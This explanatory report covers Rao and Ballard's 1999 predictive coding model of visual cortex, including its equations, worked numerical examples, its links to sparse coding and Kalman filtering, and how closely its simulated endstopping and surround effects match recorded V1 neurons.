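# Rao and Ballard's predictive coding networks: feedback predictions, prediction errors and symmetric forward and backward weights

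## Feedback in the visual system and the idea of sending only errors

A predictive coding network is a layered neural network in which each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The network changes its activities, and then its connections, to reduce the total squared error of those predictions. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known example in 1999 as a model of visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles signals from the eyes. In their model, a higher cortical area sends predictions to a lower one, and the lower area sends back only the errors in those predictions.

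Neuroscientists have taken the model as a hypothesis about what the brain's many feedback connections are for. Machine-learning researchers are interested in it because a network that corrects itself using locally available errors might learn without backpropagation, the standard method for training deep networks, which fits poorly with biology. Both groups face an odd requirement in the equations that the connections carrying errors up have exactly the same strengths as those carrying predictions down.

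### Units, weights and the transpose

Models of this kind reduce a neuron to a unit with one number, its activity, which stands roughly for a firing rate. Each connection between units has a weight, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. A unit's input is the sum of the activities of all the units that connect to it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The weights from one group of units to another are written as a matrix, a grid with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit.

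Take two units in a higher layer that predict two units in a lower layer. The first higher unit connects to the lower two with weights 1 and 0, the second with weights 2 and 3. Call this matrix U. Its transpose, Uᵀ, holds the same numbers with rows and columns exchanged:

```
U  = | 1  2 |        Uᵀ = | 1  0 |
     | 0  3 |             | 2  3 |
```

When both higher units have activity 1, the predictions for the two lower units are 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 and 0×1 + 3×1 = 3. If the lower units' actual activities are 4 and 3, the errors are 1 and 0. Multiplying these errors by Uᵀ gives a correction of 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 for the first higher unit and 2×1 + 3×0 = 2 for the second. The second unit gets twice the correction because Uᵀ sends each error back to the higher units in proportion to their weights in the prediction.

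Those two corrections also follow the direction that gradient descent would take to reduce the sum of squared errors. Gradient descent is a general method for making a quantity small. It works out how the quantity responds to a slight change in each variable, then moves every variable a little in the direction that lowers it. The sum of squared errors starts at 1² + 0² = 1, and it falls most steeply when the two higher activities change in proportion to Uᵀ times the errors. A step of one tenth of the correction moves the activities from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.2). The predictions become 3.5 and 3.6, and the sum of squared errors falls to 0.61. Further steps lead to (2, 1), where the prediction is perfect.

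A step of one half would have been too large, raising the sum to 11.25. In *A Review of Predictive Coding Algorithms*, Spratling lists sensitivity to step size among the practical weaknesses of the 1999 scheme, which is slow with small steps and unstable with large ones. A predictive coding network runs this kind of descent first on its activities, with the weights fixed (the inference phase), and then on the weights (the learning phase).

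Backpropagation is also gradient descent, but it adjusts only the weights and reduces only the error at the output. An ordinary deep network computes its output in a single pass through its layers, and a formula measures how wrong that output is. The algorithm then works backward layer by layer, using the chain rule to find how much each weight contributed to the error. At each layer, it multiplies the derivatives by the transpose of the forward weights. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, contrast this single output error with predictive coding, where every layer has its own error and each connection can learn from signals at its two ends.

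Both methods use the transpose, which a computer can get without storing a second matrix, because the program reads the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Axons, the output fibres of neurons, carry signals in one direction only, so a brain that used either method literally would need a second set of connections, each with the same weight as its counterpart in the first.

### From the eye to the cortex and back

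Signals from the retina's light-sensitive receptors pass through a few kinds of cell to the retinal ganglion cells. The fibres of these cells run from the eye to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. The signals then go to the primary visual cortex, V1, and on to V2 and further areas such as V4, which responds to complex shapes, and MT, which responds to motion. Neuroscientists call this direction feedforward and the opposite one feedback. Where one cortical area projects to another, the second almost always projects back, and V1 also sends fibres back to the LGN.

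Feedforward and feedback fibres come from different cells. Cortex has six layers, and the mathematician David Mumford, in *Work on Biology and Psychophysics of Vision*, sorts its long-range fibres by the layers where they start and end. Feedforward fibres start in the superficial layers, near the surface, and end in layer 4 of the next area. Feedback fibres start in the deep layers and end in superficial ones.

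A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene where a stimulus alone can make the neuron fire. A typical retinal ganglion cell has a small round field in which light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Neurons in V1 respond to bars and edges at a preferred orientation. The work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel led to a picture of vision as a hierarchy of feature detectors, where each stage combines the simpler detectors of the stage before. Millidge and colleagues give the deliberately crude example of a face detector built from spot detectors for the eyes and bar detectors for the mouth and nose.

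Some neurons did not fit this picture well. An endstopped cell in V1 fires strongly at a bar of the right orientation and length. If the bar is lengthened past both ends of the receptive field, the response shrinks or vanishes, although nothing inside the field has changed. Endstopping is one of several extra-classical effects, in which stimuli outside the region that can drive a neuron change its response. Such effects also occur in V2, V4 and MT. Usually the response drops when the surroundings match the centre, for example in orientation or direction of motion.

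Neurons within V1 also connect sideways to one another, and inhibition along those connections could make a cell sensitive to what lies outside its field without help from a higher area. Millidge and colleagues therefore go a bit too far when they write that such a detector should be impossible in a purely feedforward system because the cell has no access to that information. The purpose of the effect was at least as puzzling as the wiring, since it wasn't clear why a cell that responds to a line should stop responding when the line is longer. Various researchers thought endstopped cells detected curvature, corners and line ends, or places where one object hides another, but none of these ideas carried over easily to the similar effects in other areas.

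### A pixel and its neighbours

Another line of thought concerned how to send signals efficiently. Natural images are repetitive, since a pixel usually resembles its neighbors, as in a patch of blue sky. In information theory, a signal that the receiver could have guessed conveys nothing new. Horace Barlow argued around 1961 that nervous systems should remove such redundancy, because neurons use a lot of energy and can signal only a limited range of values.

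Huang and Rao (2011), in *Predictive coding*, describe the simplest case, in which an encoder predicts a pixel's brightness as a weighted average of its neighbours on either side and sends only the difference between the real value and the prediction. The weights are chosen to minimise the squared error summed over many pixels. If the neighbours have values of 100 and 102 and the weights are equal, the prediction is 101, so for a pixel of 103 the encoder sends 2. On a natural photograph, the differences span a much narrower range than the raw values and are almost uncorrelated with one another. The best weights, plotted against position, resemble the receptive field of a retinal ganglion cell, with a centre of one sign and a surround of the other.

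Engineers had been sending only errors for decades. Early video schemes subtracted each frame from the one before, which greatly reduces the data to send when a few things move against a still background. The saving depends on good predictions. According to *Automatic Adaptation to Fast Input Changes in a Time-Invariant Neural Circuit* (2015), the input must contain stable correlations and the circuit must be able to adapt to them. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours saves nothing when the image is random static.

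Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) applied the idea to the eye in *Predictive coding*. They proposed that the inhibitory surround computes a statistical prediction of the signal at the centre, and that the cell transmits the difference between the signal and the prediction. The cell can then use its whole output range for a narrow band of intensities, which makes fine detail easier to distinguish from the noise that later stages add.

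The proposal also predicted that the surround should become weaker and wider in dim light, because the signal from each receptor is then unreliable and a good guess has to average over more of them. Srinivasan and colleagues found this change in the first relay neurons of the fly's compound eye, though Huang and Rao note that the measured widening was smaller than the theory called for. Huang and Rao also describe a later test in which Hosoya and colleagues showed salamander retina a flickering checkerboard for 13.5 seconds at a time, with one set of squares always bright when the other was dark. A typical ganglion cell adjusted its subtraction to the new statistics, with its sensitivity to checkerboards changing by a factor of about 0.57 and its sensitivity to uniform fields by a factor of 1.4.

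This is decent evidence that early vision removes what is predictable, but none of it involves a higher area. In the scheme of Srinivasan and colleagues, as Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii describe it, the prediction comes from nearby receptors through feedforward inhibition.

"Prediction" here also means a guess about the present, but recent work suggests that the retina predicts future input. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained a model retina of spiking units on natural movies, either to encode the current frame or to predict a later one. The version that predicted about a tenth of a second ahead matched recordings from several species better. It also responded when an expected flash failed to appear, as real ganglion cells do, while the version trained on the current frame did not. Rao and Ballard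 ran their simulations on still images, and their network predicts only the current activity of a lower level.

### Mumford's proposal for feedback

According to Mumford, most neurophysiologists believed that feedback in sensory areas served only to focus attention on parts of the incoming signal. In 1992 he proposed a much larger role for it. A higher area, which represents the input more abstractly, sends down from its deep layers a reconstruction, or template, of the lower area's expected data. The lower area compares the template with its actual data and sends up, from its superficial layers, the features that the template failed to predict. All areas do this simultaneously, in repeated loops, until their descriptions agree. In statistical terms, Mumford held that feedback carries priors, which are expectations built from memory that the brain combines with sensory evidence.

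The argument that sending only errors is economical fits the cortex better than the retina. In engineering, the receiver gets the prediction coefficients along with the differences, so it can rebuild the original picture. Spratling observes that the areas downstream of the retina get only the differences, so they lose whatever the retina subtracted. In Mumford's cortical loop, the area that receives the error also made the prediction, so it already has the part that was subtracted.

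Mumford offered no simulations, and Millidge and colleagues think this is why the theory had limited influence at first. Rao and Ballard built a small working network on much the same plan, trained it on photographs of natural scenes, and reported that its error units showed endstopping.

### Three meanings of "predictive coding", and two of "forward"

The name "predictive coding" now covers three things that are easily confused. The first is the coding principle of subtracting a prediction from a signal and transmitting the remainder, which speech compression uses and the fly's eye seems to use too. The second is Rao and Ballard's 1999 network, with its hierarchy, equations and matched weights. The third is a broad theory of the brain, which Jiang and Rao (2022), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, present as a unifying framework for perception, action and the organisation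 of the neocortex. Versions of this theory, many of them due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also explain attention and movement as ways of managing prediction error. Even within the narrower technical literature, Spratling counts five distinct algorithms called predictive coding, including a cortical model that computes its errors by division instead of subtraction.

Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others. A fly neuron that subtracts its neighbours' average supports the principle but does not show whether V2 sends predictions to V1. A brain could also rely on prediction in the broad sense with circuits quite unlike Rao and Ballard's. This report covers the 1999 network and its direct descendants.

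The word "forward" is used inconsistently. In anatomy, and in Rao and Ballard's model, feedforward connections lead away from the eye and carry errors. Millidge and colleagues, like much of the machine-learning literature, use "forward weights" for the connections that carry predictions. They also distinguish two ways to train such a network as a classifier, with an image at one end and its label at the other. In "forward mode" predictions run from label to image, and in "backwards mode" they run from image to label, as in the forward pass of an ordinary network.

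| Network | Predictions run | Errors run |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 model of cortex | from higher area to lower | from lower area to higher |
| Classifier in "forward mode" | from label to image | from image to label |
| Classifier in "backwards mode" | from image to label | from label to image |

Naming connections by what they carry is safer. Prediction weights, U, carry predictions from one level to the next, in either direction, and error weights, W, carry prediction errors the opposite way. When W = Uᵀ, as in the small example above, the weights are tied, or symmetric, meaning that each error connection has the same strength as the prediction connection between the same two units. The 1999 paper uses W for a different matrix, called M here, which describes inhibition among the units of a single level.

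## The 1999 model: equations for predictions, errors and learning

Rao and Ballard derived their network from the assumption that a few hidden causes, such as an object's shape or the light falling on it, combine to produce an image's pixel values. The visual system receives only the pixels and has to infer the causes. Rao and Ballard expressed this task mathematically and used calculus to derive the equations for the units and the weights. These equations determine most of the network's wiring.

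### From causes to pixels

Let I stand for the pixel values in a small patch of an image, and r for the strengths of the causes behind it. The model assumes

```
I = f(Ur) + noise
```

Each column of U is a small picture of what one cause adds to the patch at strength 1. Multiplying U by r scales these pictures and adds them up. The function f then acts on each pixel separately. In the linear version of the model, f changes nothing. In the nonlinear version, it is tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps every value between −1 and 1. The noise is the part of the patch that the causes don't account for. It is Gaussian (a bell curve), with mean zero and variance σ².

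The causes have causes of their own. Edges in neighbouring patches may all belong to one long contour, which a higher level can represent with its own activities r_h and weights U_h:

```
r = r_td + noise,    where r_td = f(U_h r_h)
```

Here r_td is the top-down prediction of r, and this noise has a separate variance, σ_td². In Rao and Ballard's model, each low-level group of units receives input from only a small patch of the image, because the dendrites that collect a real neuron's input have limited reach. One set of higher-level causes generates the causes for several adjoining patches, so units cover more of the image at each step up the hierarchy.

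A small example has two pixels and one cause. Let U = (1, 1), so the cause adds the same brightness to both pixels, and let the pixels be I = (2, 1). The level above predicts r_td = 1. The variances are σ² = 1 and σ_td² = 10, the values Rao and Ballard used in their endstopping simulations, and f is linear. No value of r fits this patch exactly, because the model predicts the same value for both pixels and the pixels differ.

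### The energy and its meaning

The network tries to reduce a single number, the energy:

```
E = (1/σ²) |I − f(Ur)|²  +  (1/σ_td²) |r − r_td|²  +  g(r)  +  h(U)
```

The bars with the superscript 2 denote a sum of squares. The energy adds up the squared errors in predicting the image and those in predicting r, each divided by its noise variance. The penalty g(r) discourages large activities, and h(U) discourages large weights. For the endstopping simulations, Rao and Ballard used sums of squares for both penalties, multiplied by constants α and λ.

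The squared errors in E come from assuming that the errors are Gaussian. The probability density of a Gaussian error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), so its negative logarithm is e²/2σ² plus a constant. Independent probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum over all pixels is the squared-error term in E apart from a factor of two. The penalties are the negative logarithms of prior probabilities, which describe how likely various activities and weights were before the image arrived. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the causes given the image is proportional to the probability of the image given the causes times the prior probability of the causes. The causes that minimize E are therefore the most probable ones, known as the maximum a posteriori estimate.

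In the example, E is 5.1 at r = 0, 1.0 at r = 1 and 1.1 at r = 2. Its minimum is 0.524, near r = 1.476. The probability density is proportional to exp(−E/2), so that value of r is about ten times as probable as r = 0.

The 1999 paper equates the squared-error part of E with the negative log probability, while Jiang and Rao call the two proportional. Strictly, the squared-error part is twice the negative log probability, minus a constant. The factor of two doesn't move the minimum as long as the penalties have the same factor, which can be absorbed into α and λ. The constant contains the logarithm of each variance, which Millidge and colleagues keep. Rao and Ballard could drop it because they fixed the variances by hand. A network that learned its own variances would need it, since otherwise the network could lower E just by increasing the variances.

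E can also be interpreted using information theory, where the negative logarithm of an event's probability gives the length of the shortest code for that event. Under this interpretation, E is the total length of the code needed to describe an image by sending the causes, the weights and the leftover errors. More elaborate causes leave smaller errors but take longer to describe, and E is lowest when the total description is shortest. This principle, called minimum description length, connects the model to the older idea of saving effort by transmitting only errors.

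### The inference phase

To find the best r, the network follows the gradient of E downhill with the weights fixed. The gradient has three parts:

```
dr/dt =   (k₁/σ²) Uᵀ F (I − f(Ur))      error from below
        + (k₁/σ_td²) (r_td − r)         pull toward the prediction from above
        − (k₁/2) g′(r)                  penalty on activity
```

The constant k₁ sets how fast r changes. The matrix F holds the slope of f at each pixel. It has no effect in the linear model, but with tanh it shrinks the correction from any pixel whose prediction is near its limit. If the summed input for a pixel is 2, the slope is only about 0.07, so even a large error there hardly changes r. The transpose Uᵀ comes from differentiating Ur with respect to r.

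With k₁ = 0.5, no penalty and a start from r = 0, the example runs as follows:

| Step | r | Residual I − Ur | Error from below | Pull from above | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.55 | (0.45, −0.55) | −0.1 | −0.055 | 0.535 |
| 2 | 1.4725 | (0.5275, −0.4725) | 0.055 | −0.047 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 1.476 | (0.524, −0.476) | 0.047 | −0.048 | 0.524 |

At each step, r moves by half the sum of the two correction columns. It overshoots slightly, then converges to 3.1/2.1, or about 1.476, with its distance from that value shrinking twentyfold at every step. If k₁ were above about 0.95, the estimate would instead swing more widely with each step.

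When the network settles, the pixels still differ from their predictions by 0.524 and −0.476, and r still exceeds the prediction from above by 0.476. r stops changing because the image errors push it up by 0.048, while the error from the higher level, divided by 10, pushes it down by the same amount.

In a full network, r_td would change too. The higher level has an equation of the same form, in which r takes the place of the image and r − r_td is the error from below. In the example, r is above its prediction, so the higher level would raise r_td. If nothing else constrained that level, both r and r_td would converge to 1.5, the average of the two pixels.

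Nearly all of the first step, 1.5 out of 1.55, comes from the image multiplied by Uᵀ and k₁. Jiang and Rao use this to reconcile the model with the traditional picture of vision as a feedforward sweep. If all activities and predictions start at zero, the first update at each level has the form of a layer in an ordinary deep network, and later updates refine the result. But Millidge and colleagues write that predictive coding has no direct feedforward pass. Both descriptions are right, because the network always sends errors upward, and when the prediction is zero, the error equals the signal. In Rao and Ballard's own simulations, the first predictions were random, so the first signals sent upward were the errors in those random predictions.

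With the sum-of-squares penalty and α = 1, the example settles at exactly 1 instead of 1.476. For other simulations, Rao and Ballard used α log(1 + r²), summed over the units, which gives r = 1.24 in the example. This penalty pulls a unit toward zero almost as strongly as the squared one at r = 0.1, but only a tenth as strongly at r = 3. Small activities therefore shrink toward zero while large ones are mostly preserved, so the network represents each image with a few strongly active units, which is called a sparse code. Jiang and Rao therefore treat the sparse coding model that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996 as a special case with one level and a prior that favours zeros.

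### Which units do what

Rao and Ballard assigned each part of the calculation to a population of model neurons. A module at the first level contains four:

| Population | What it carries | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward units | the image residual, weighted by Uᵀ | to the value units |
| Value units | the current estimate, r | to the feedback units and error units |
| Feedback units | the prediction f(Ur) | down, to be subtracted from the image |
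| Error units | the difference r − r_td | up to the next level, and back to r |

A module's error units compare r with the prediction from above. The error in predicting the image, I − f(Ur), arises one level down, where the image enters. Each module therefore receives one error from below and produces another for the level above. In *Dendritic predictive coding*, Mikulasch, Rudelt and colleagues (2022) find the scheme elegant because its error units both signal a mismatch to the next level and correct the activity in their own.

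Every quantity in the equation for r comes from the module itself or from an adjacent level, so updating a unit in the first level requires no information about the whole network's performance.

### The learning phase

The weights follow the same energy downhill, but more slowly:

```
dU/dt = (k₂/σ²) F (I − f(Ur)) rᵀ − k₂ λ U
```

Each weight connects one cause to one pixel. It changes by the error at that pixel multiplied by the activity of that cause, and decays slightly toward zero. If a pixel is brighter than predicted while a cause is active, the weight between them increases, so the cause predicts a brighter pixel next time.

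At the settled state of the example, the residual times the activity is (0.524 × 1.476, −0.476 × 1.476), or (0.773, −0.703). With a learning rate k₂ of 0.1 and no decay, the weights change from (1, 1) to (1.077, 0.930). r then settles at about 1.50, and the energy falls from 0.524 to 0.328. Repeated updates on this one image would bring the weights toward (2, 1), where r = 1 matches both the image and the higher level's prediction exactly. A decay constant of λ = 0.02, the value in the 1999 simulations, would also subtract 0.002 from each weight in the first update.

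The weight decay also stops the weights from growing ever larger while the activities shrink. Doubling every weight and halving every activity leaves the prediction Ur unchanged, so the image error alone can't determine their scale. A penalty on activity alone would therefore favour ever smaller activities and ever larger weights.

Rao and Ballard described the rule as Hebbian, meaning that a connection changes according to the product of the activities on its two sides. For the prediction weights, the sending activity is r and the receiving activity is the residual. Jiang and Rao reverse these roles for Uᵀ, which leaves the product unchanged.

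The populations in the 1999 paper don't quite fit this description. There, the synapses of U are on feedback units, which output the prediction, and the residual appears only in the next cell. In Millidge and colleagues' circuit, value units connect directly to the error units below them, so the residual is the activity of the receiving cell, as a Hebbian rule requires. The claim that the network learns from purely local signals depends on this small change.

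Learning should wait until r has settled, because a residual computed before then partly reflects a poor estimate rather than poor weights. Jiang and Rao describe k₂ as much smaller than k₁. In the endstopping simulations, however, k₂ began at 1, twice the value of k₁. Rao and Ballard divided it by 1.015 after every 40 training inputs, so it stayed above k₁ for about the first 1,900. The simulations kept inference and learning separate by letting the network settle on each image before changing its weights.

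This alternation does not guarantee the best model of the images. Rao (1999), in *An optimal estimation approach to visual perception and learning*, points out that the cost function of a closely related linear model is convex (bowl-shaped) in the activities alone and in the weights alone, but not in both together. With fixed weights and a suitable step size, the linear network with squared penalties reaches the same r from any starting point, but learning can end with different weights depending on the initial ones.

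### Precision

Precision is the inverse of a noise variance, and it determines how much an error counts. In the example, each pixel has a precision of 1 and the prediction from above has a precision of 0.1. The two pixels alone would give r = 1.5, with a total weight of 2, and the higher level alone would give r = 1, with a weight of 0.1. The settled value is their weighted average, (2 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1)/2.1 = 1.476.

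The estimate moves closer to the higher level's prediction as that prediction becomes more reliable. Lowering σ_td² from 10 to 1 gives r = 1.33, and lowering it to 0.1 gives r = 1.08. Raising the noise in the image has the same effect, because without a penalty the final value depends only on the ratio of the variances. A network with the right variances would therefore give more weight to the higher level's prediction in fog than in daylight.

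The 1999 model can't make that adjustment by itself. Its variances are constants, and all the pixels in a patch share the same one, so a pixel from an object in front of the scene counts as much as any other. Rao addressed this in a related model by setting a pixel's weight to zero whenever its squared error exceeded a threshold. The model could then recognise a familiar object that was partly hidden, and afterwards identify the object in front from the pixels it had ignored. Rao interpreted this as a form of attention.

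*Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits* proposes one way neurons might divide an error by a variance. In this model, cells in cortical layers 2 and 3 subtract the prediction from the stimulus in their dendrites. Inhibitory cells that have learned how variable the stimulus is then scale down the output near the cell body. Positive and negative errors have separate versions of the circuit. The model shows that a plausible circuit could do the division, but Rao and Ballard's results don't depend on it because they set the precisions themselves.

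### The same activity without error units

When f is linear, the error from below, Uᵀ(I − Ur), multiplies out to UᵀI − UᵀUr. Writing M for the lateral matrix UᵀU gives another form of the inference equation:

```
dr/dt = (k₁/σ²) UᵀI − (k₁/σ²) M r + (k₁/σ_td²) (r_td − r) − (k₁/2) g′(r)
```

The image now reaches the value units directly through Uᵀ, and the value units inhibit one another through M, so no unit has to hold the residual I − Ur. In the example, M is 2. When r = 1.55, the image contributes 3 and inhibition subtracts 2 × 1.55 = 3.1. The difference, −0.1, equals the error from below in the table of steps.

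With a single cause, M is only a unit's inhibition of itself. For two causes whose pictures are (1, 0) and (2, 3), the matrix is

```
M = | 1   2 |
    | 2  13 |
```

The two units inhibit each other with strength 2, which is the overlap of their pictures, 1×2 + 0×3. Units that predict the same pixels therefore compete to explain them. If the overlap is zero, the units have no effect on each other, and if it is negative, they excite each other.

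The activity of the value units changes over time in the same way in both versions, provided that any error units respond instantly. One therefore could not tell from recordings of value units alone whether a circuit subtracts its predictions in separate error units or through inhibition within a level. Rao and Ballard accordingly noted that lateral connections might produce some of the extra-classical effects they attributed to feedback.

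The two versions are wired differently, with errors travelling up the hierarchy in the original form and activities travelling up it in the rewritten form. A search for error units in the cortex therefore tests only one implementation, and failure to find them would not count against the inference equation. *With or without you* (2017) argues more broadly that Bayesian inference can use predictive coding but can also work with a variety of other representations.

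Mikulasch and colleagues developed the lateral version into a full alternative in which no cell serves only to signal errors. In their model, input from the lower area arrives at a neuron's basal dendrites, near the cell body, where inhibition from neighbouring neurons cancels whatever those neurons already account for. The remaining voltage is the error from below. Feedback arrives at the apical dendrite, which extends toward the surface of the cortex. There it meets a signal of the neuron's own activity, so the voltage represents the error relative to the prediction from above.

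This arrangement complicates learning because the entries of M are products of the entries of U, so the lateral connections must change whenever U changes. In the example, one weight update moves M from 2 to 2.025. Mikulasch and colleagues let inhibitory connections adjust until they balance the input at each dendrite, but as of 2022, researchers had shown how to coordinate the two sets of weights only for a single level.

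### Descent from the Kalman filter

The 1999 model's method of correcting an estimate by a weighted error came from engineering. In *Dynamic Model of Visual Recognition Predicts Neural Response Properties*, Rao and Ballard (1997) modelled visual cortex with a Kalman filter, a 1960 method for tracking a changing state through noisy measurements. Their 1997 model accounted for certain responses in the cortex of a monkey freely viewing natural images, and they suspected that a similar model might explain endstopping.

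A Kalman filter predicts the next state, compares the expected measurement with the actual one, and adds a fraction of the difference to its estimate. Rao illustrates this with a running average. After the numbers 4 and 6, the average is 5. If the next number is 11, it differs from the average by 6, and adding one third of that difference to 5 gives the new average, 7. The fraction, called the gain, shrinks as the estimate becomes more reliable.

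In the two-pixel example, with r_td = 1 as the prior estimate, the filter needs only one correction. The image minus its prediction is (1, 0), Uᵀ turns this into 1, and the gain is 1/2.1. The new estimate is 1 + 0.476 = 1.476, the value that the 1999 network approaches in several steps. For many causes, however, computing the right gain requires inverting large matrices. Rao replaced the varying part of the gain with a constant and noted that the filter then performs gradient descent on the same squared errors, which is how inference works in the 1999 model. With this change, the network no longer computes how uncertain its estimate is.

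An ordinary Kalman filter computes its prior estimate from the previous moment's estimate, using a matrix V that describes how the state changes over time, whereas the 1999 network gets its prior estimate from the level above. Rao and Ballard include a recurrent matrix V as an option, but they did not need it for their simulations on still images.

Later researchers brought prediction over time back into the model. In *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction* (2024), Millidge, Tang and colleagues object that the early Kalman models did not describe how a biological network could carry out the filter's computations. Their network adds recurrent connections to the static model, so that each estimate must fit both the current input and a prediction from the previous estimate. On linear tracking tasks, it is nearly as accurate as a Kalman filter while using only local signals and Hebbian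 learning. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (2026) continues this work with recurrent networks that learn from sequences.

### Spikes and negative errors

The units of the 1999 model also don't produce spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses that neurons send to one another. Their activities are continuous numbers that can be negative, like the residual of −0.476 in the example, whereas a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. Rao and Ballard suggested that the cortex might use separate neurons for positive and negative errors, much as some retinal cells respond to light and others to dark, but they did not model this.

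*Predictive coding with spiking neurons and feedforward gist signaling* implements the suggestion by splitting each error unit in two. The input excites one unit and inhibits the other, while the prediction has the opposite effect on each, so each unit can signal errors of one sign with ordinary spikes.

Mikulasch and colleagues doubt that separate populations for positive and negative errors suit the learning rule. A single synapse has to strengthen after a positive error and weaken after a negative one, and it is unclear how it would combine signals from the two populations. One cell could instead signal both kinds of error as departures from a steady firing rate, but that rate would have to be high, and neurons in the cortex mostly fire slowly. The voltage in a dendrite can move above or below its resting level without any spikes, which is one reason they prefer models that compute errors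 there.

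## Simulation: what the 1999 network reproduced of visual cortex

Rao and Ballard tested their equations by training a network on photographs, then showing it the bars and striped patterns that physiologists use to study single neurons. They compared the form of its error units' responses with published recordings from cats and monkeys, but reported no statistical measure of fit.

### The network and what it learned

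For the endstopping simulations, Rao and Ballard filtered five natural images to imitate processing in the retina and LGN. They cut out three overlapping patches at a time, each 16 by 16 pixels and shifted 5 pixels sideways from the one before, which together covered a strip 16 pixels high and 26 wide. Each patch went to its own level-1 module, with 32 value units and 32 error units. One level-2 module with 128 value units received input from all three modules and sent predictions back to them, so it could use the two outer patches to predict activity in the middle module.

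After training on several thousand patches, the level-1 weights resembled edges and bars at various orientations, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in V1. The level-2 weights combined several of these features. This result depended partly on the set-up, because Rao and Ballard faded each patch toward its borders, which kept the learned features in the centre. In a second network they replaced the fading with a sparse penalty, and small oriented features appeared at different positions within the patch.

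These receptive fields are weak evidence for feedback, so the case for it depends on the error units. Olshausen and Field had already obtained similar receptive fields from a single-level sparse code, and Zhu and Rozell (2013) point out in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* that the basic predictive coding model needs an added sparsity constraint to account for them. ngc-learn's *Hierarchical Predictive Coding (Rao & Ballard; 1999)*, an open-source version, trains the model and displays its receptive fields.

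### Why a longer bar leaves a smaller error

In photographs, a short bar in one small region is usually part of a longer contour, so a level-2 unit trained on photographs learns to predict the contour's pieces together.

Suppose the patches don't overlap and each of the three modules has one value unit, whose activity is 1 when a piece of bar fills its patch. One level-2 unit predicts all three value units with weights (1, 1, 1). A bar that fills only the middle patch gives level-1 activities of (0, 1, 0). The level-2 unit makes the same prediction for every patch, and the squared error is smallest when that prediction is the average, 1/3. The middle error unit therefore has activity 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

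If the bar extends into a second patch, the average rises to 2/3 and the middle error falls to 1/3. If it fills all three patches, the prediction is 1 and the error is zero, even though the input to the middle patch has not changed. Without feedback, the prediction would be zero and the middle error would stay at 1 for every length of bar.

In the trained network, many error units in the central module responded to a short dark bar but responded little or not at all when the bar extended into the neighbouring patches.

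Rao and Ballard tested the assumption about photographs separately. They found the dominant orientation of a 16-by-16 patch at each of several thousand random places in a set of natural images. They then measured how well the patch correlated with others up to 50 pixels away, both along that orientation and at right angles to it. The average correlation along the dominant orientation stayed positive out to 50 pixels, almost twice the width of the strip that the level-2 module covered. It was also higher than the correlation at right angles at all three image sizes they tried. A contour's continuation is therefore predictable in natural images, but any circuit that has learned this regularity could use it, including one within V1.

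### How closely the error units resembled real cells

Rao and Ballard measured endstopping as the percentage drop from a unit's peak response to its average response for bars longer than 18 pixels. They counted a unit as endstopped if the drop exceeded 50%. Of the 32 error units in the central module, 28 were endstopped with feedback and only 5 without it. The preferred orientations of those five did not quite match the test bar's.

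The loss of endstopping follows almost directly from the definition of an error unit. Removing the top-down prediction leaves only the value unit's activity, which did not fall in the same way for long bars. The test establishes what causes endstopping in the network, but identifying its cause in cortex requires experiments on cortex.

Rao and Ballard plotted one error unit's response against bar length, next to the same curve for a cell from layers 2 and 3 of cat V1. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. On average, the model's error units responded best to bars about 4.5 pixels long, which is 45% of the longer side of their receptive fields (roughly 5 by 10 pixels). The corresponding figures for two cat cells were 57% and 33%.

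Rao and Ballard called the model's curve a "parameter-free prediction" because it came from image statistics and they had not fitted it to the recordings. That is a strength, though they chose the variances, penalties and patch size by hand.

The agreement is harder to judge for whole populations of cells. According to Zhu and Rozell, many studies of cats and monkeys find that a large share of V1 cells show little surround suppression, and nobody has shown that the 1999 model reproduces this spread. Endstopping in 28 of 32 units seems too high by comparison, but that count covers only error units, and the model does not specify what fraction of V1 cells are error units.

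### Gratings and textures

To study other extra-classical effects, Rao and Ballard trained another network on ten natural images, using the tanh function and the sparse penalty. Nine level-1 modules, arranged three by three, each received a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the patches together covered a square of 14 by 14 pixels. The modules sent their errors to one level-2 module of 64 units.

Rao and Ballard first showed one error unit a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) within its receptive field. Adding a surrounding grating of the same orientation reduced the response by 85.3%. When the surrounding stripes had a different orientation, the response was 19.1% higher than with the central grating alone. The surround on its own had little effect.

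The middle error can also increase in the three-patch example. Suppose a crossed surround pushes the two outer value units to −0.2, while the middle one stays at 1. The average is then 0.2, which is a worse prediction for the centre, and the middle error is 0.8, compared with 0.67 for the centre alone.

Rao and Ballard also used textures from two studies of macaque V1. With one set, an error unit responded most when the central bar stood out from its neighbours. With the other, the responses to a uniform texture and to one with an orientation contrast became more different as the network settled, until they differed by 93.5%.

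The directions of these effects agree with recordings. Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) found that a surrounding grating always suppressed a macaque V1 neuron's response when the grating had the neuron's preferred orientation. Their sizes are less informative because each of the model's percentages comes from a single unit. In the macaque study that supplied the first set of textures, adding a surround reduced responses by 34% on average, and about a fifth of the cells showed no significant suppression from any of the surrounds.

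### Feedback or inhibition within V1

The figure comparing the model with the cat cell also shows a curve for each without endstopping. Rao and Ballard removed endstopping from the model by switching off feedback from level 2, while Bolz and Gilbert removed it from the cat cell by inactivating layer 6 of V1, the same area as the recorded cell. The two interventions are not equivalent, and Bolz and Gilbert attributed endstopping to connections between the layers of V1.

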